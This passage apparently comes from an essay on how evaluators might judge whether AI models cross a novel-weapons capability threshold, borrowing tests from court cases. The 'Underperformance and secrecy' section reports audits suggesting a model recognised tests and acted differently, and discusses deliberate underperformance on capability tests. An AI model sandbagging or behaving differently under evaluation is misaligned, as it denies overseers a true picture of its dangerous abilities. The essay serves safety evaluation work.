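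This reply works for one decision but less well for a series of them. Suppose ten models meet the threshold and evaluators have a 5% chance of wrongly clearing each one. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A court system can tolerate some wrong verdicts because each usually affects a few people, but a single wrongly cleared model could cause a catastrophe. Evaluators would need a much lower error rate than courts do, or safeguards that still work after a model is wrongly cleared.

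### Underperformance and secrecy

Unlike the plastic Big Bird that a customs judge examines, an AI model may perform differently when it is tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema, discusses Anthropic's audits of how Mythos 5.2 behaves. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much difference this awareness made. The audits concern behaviour, not scientific ability, so the figures do not show that Mythos 5.2 hides what it can do, but they make a low score on a capability test harder to trust.

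Artifacts have performed differently under test before. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Heron's evaluators could similarly place the same problems in what looks like ordinary research. If Heron then solved 16 of the 20 verification and validation problems instead of 13, the estimated chance of finishing the project would rise from 53% to 65%, almost exactly what the specialists' scores imply.

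Tests will become harder to disguise as models get better at recognising them, but evaluators can treat successes and failures differently. A success under fair conditions shows that Heron can solve the problem, but after a failure evaluators still have to rule out refusal, poor tools and deliberate underperformance before concluding that it can't.

Trials depend on openness, but a public hearing about Heron might teach people how to build a weapon. Courts already hold closed hearings and restrict who may read trade secrets or classified documents. Outside reviewers can work similarly. METR had access to non-public material when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, and it still criticised the evidence in public. It later updated its review but recommended that readers use the original, which judged the report as METR had received it.

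Under Anthropic's policy, a full outside review follows much the same pattern. The reviewer receives the risk report with only legally required redactions, has 30 days to comment, and can publish its disagreements if it leaves out confidential details. But crossing the novel-weapons threshold does not trigger such a review. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* called the lack of an outside check on that part of the Mythos 5.1 assessment "highly concerning".

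Reviewers can therefore answer much of the secrecy objection, but they cannot fully replace published reasons. Lawyers learn from decided cases because they can read why one side won. If the Heron evaluators published their results stage by stage, they would tell a hostile team exactly which skill it had to find elsewhere. They could safely publish the definition, the standard of proof, the number of teams and the final probability. An outsider could then check the arithmetic but could not judge whether the proxy project was a good one.

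### Speed and the purposes of the law

The Ross litigation took about six years to reach its appeal ruling, but AI developers move much faster. Anthropic judged in a system card dated 22 September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 did not meet the novel-weapons threshold, and it released Mythos 5.2 less than seven weeks later, on 9 November. Even Heron's three-month trial would take longer than that.

Evaluators can, however, ask the same questions as courts without taking as long. Much of the delay in court comes from procedure and appeals that a company or regulator doesn't have to copy. METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research mainly on what it already knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including results on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten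 working days.

The fixed 2023 baseline also saves time, because the teams with 2023 models and the teams with the specialist would not have to repeat the project for each new model. The next trial would need only 20 new teams instead of 80, as long as the project stays secret. Otherwise a developer could train a model on it, even by accident. The stage tests take days and could show which models need a full trial. The developer could begin that trial with an early version of the model and check afterwards that the finished version performs no better.

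These measures might keep up with steady progress, but a sudden jump in capability would be harder to catch, and Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's current methods would detect one in advance. After such a jump, the developer might have to delay the release until the trial was over. The delay would be costly but far shorter than a lawsuit.

The last and most fundamental objection is that judges developed these tests to balance interests, not to measure danger. Copyright judges set aside functional similarities so that nobody can own a method, and patent judges compare every element so that competitors know what they must avoid. Neither rule is about public safety. The gun cases come closer, but the judges in those cases were interpreting particular statutes.

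Evaluators do best to borrow the question from each test and then check whether the reason for the legal rule applies. Heron's evaluators had to depart from the law several times. They kept the functional parts of the specialist's work, counted the team's own skills towards each stage, and gave less weight to recruitment choices than a competition lawyer would. A sceptic could reply that the results depended mostly on the evaluators' own judgment about danger, and that a careful evaluator might have thought of all six questions without reading any case law.

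That is largely true. The probability of 60% came from the trial and the panel, and no legal test could have supplied it. But each legal test comes with a stated reason, so evaluators can tell when the test stops making sense for weapons. A developer that set a pass mark of 80% without a stated reason would have no such check. Heron scores above that mark on the full set of problems (89%) and below it on the filtered set (75%), and the developer would have no basis in the pass mark for choosing between the two scores.
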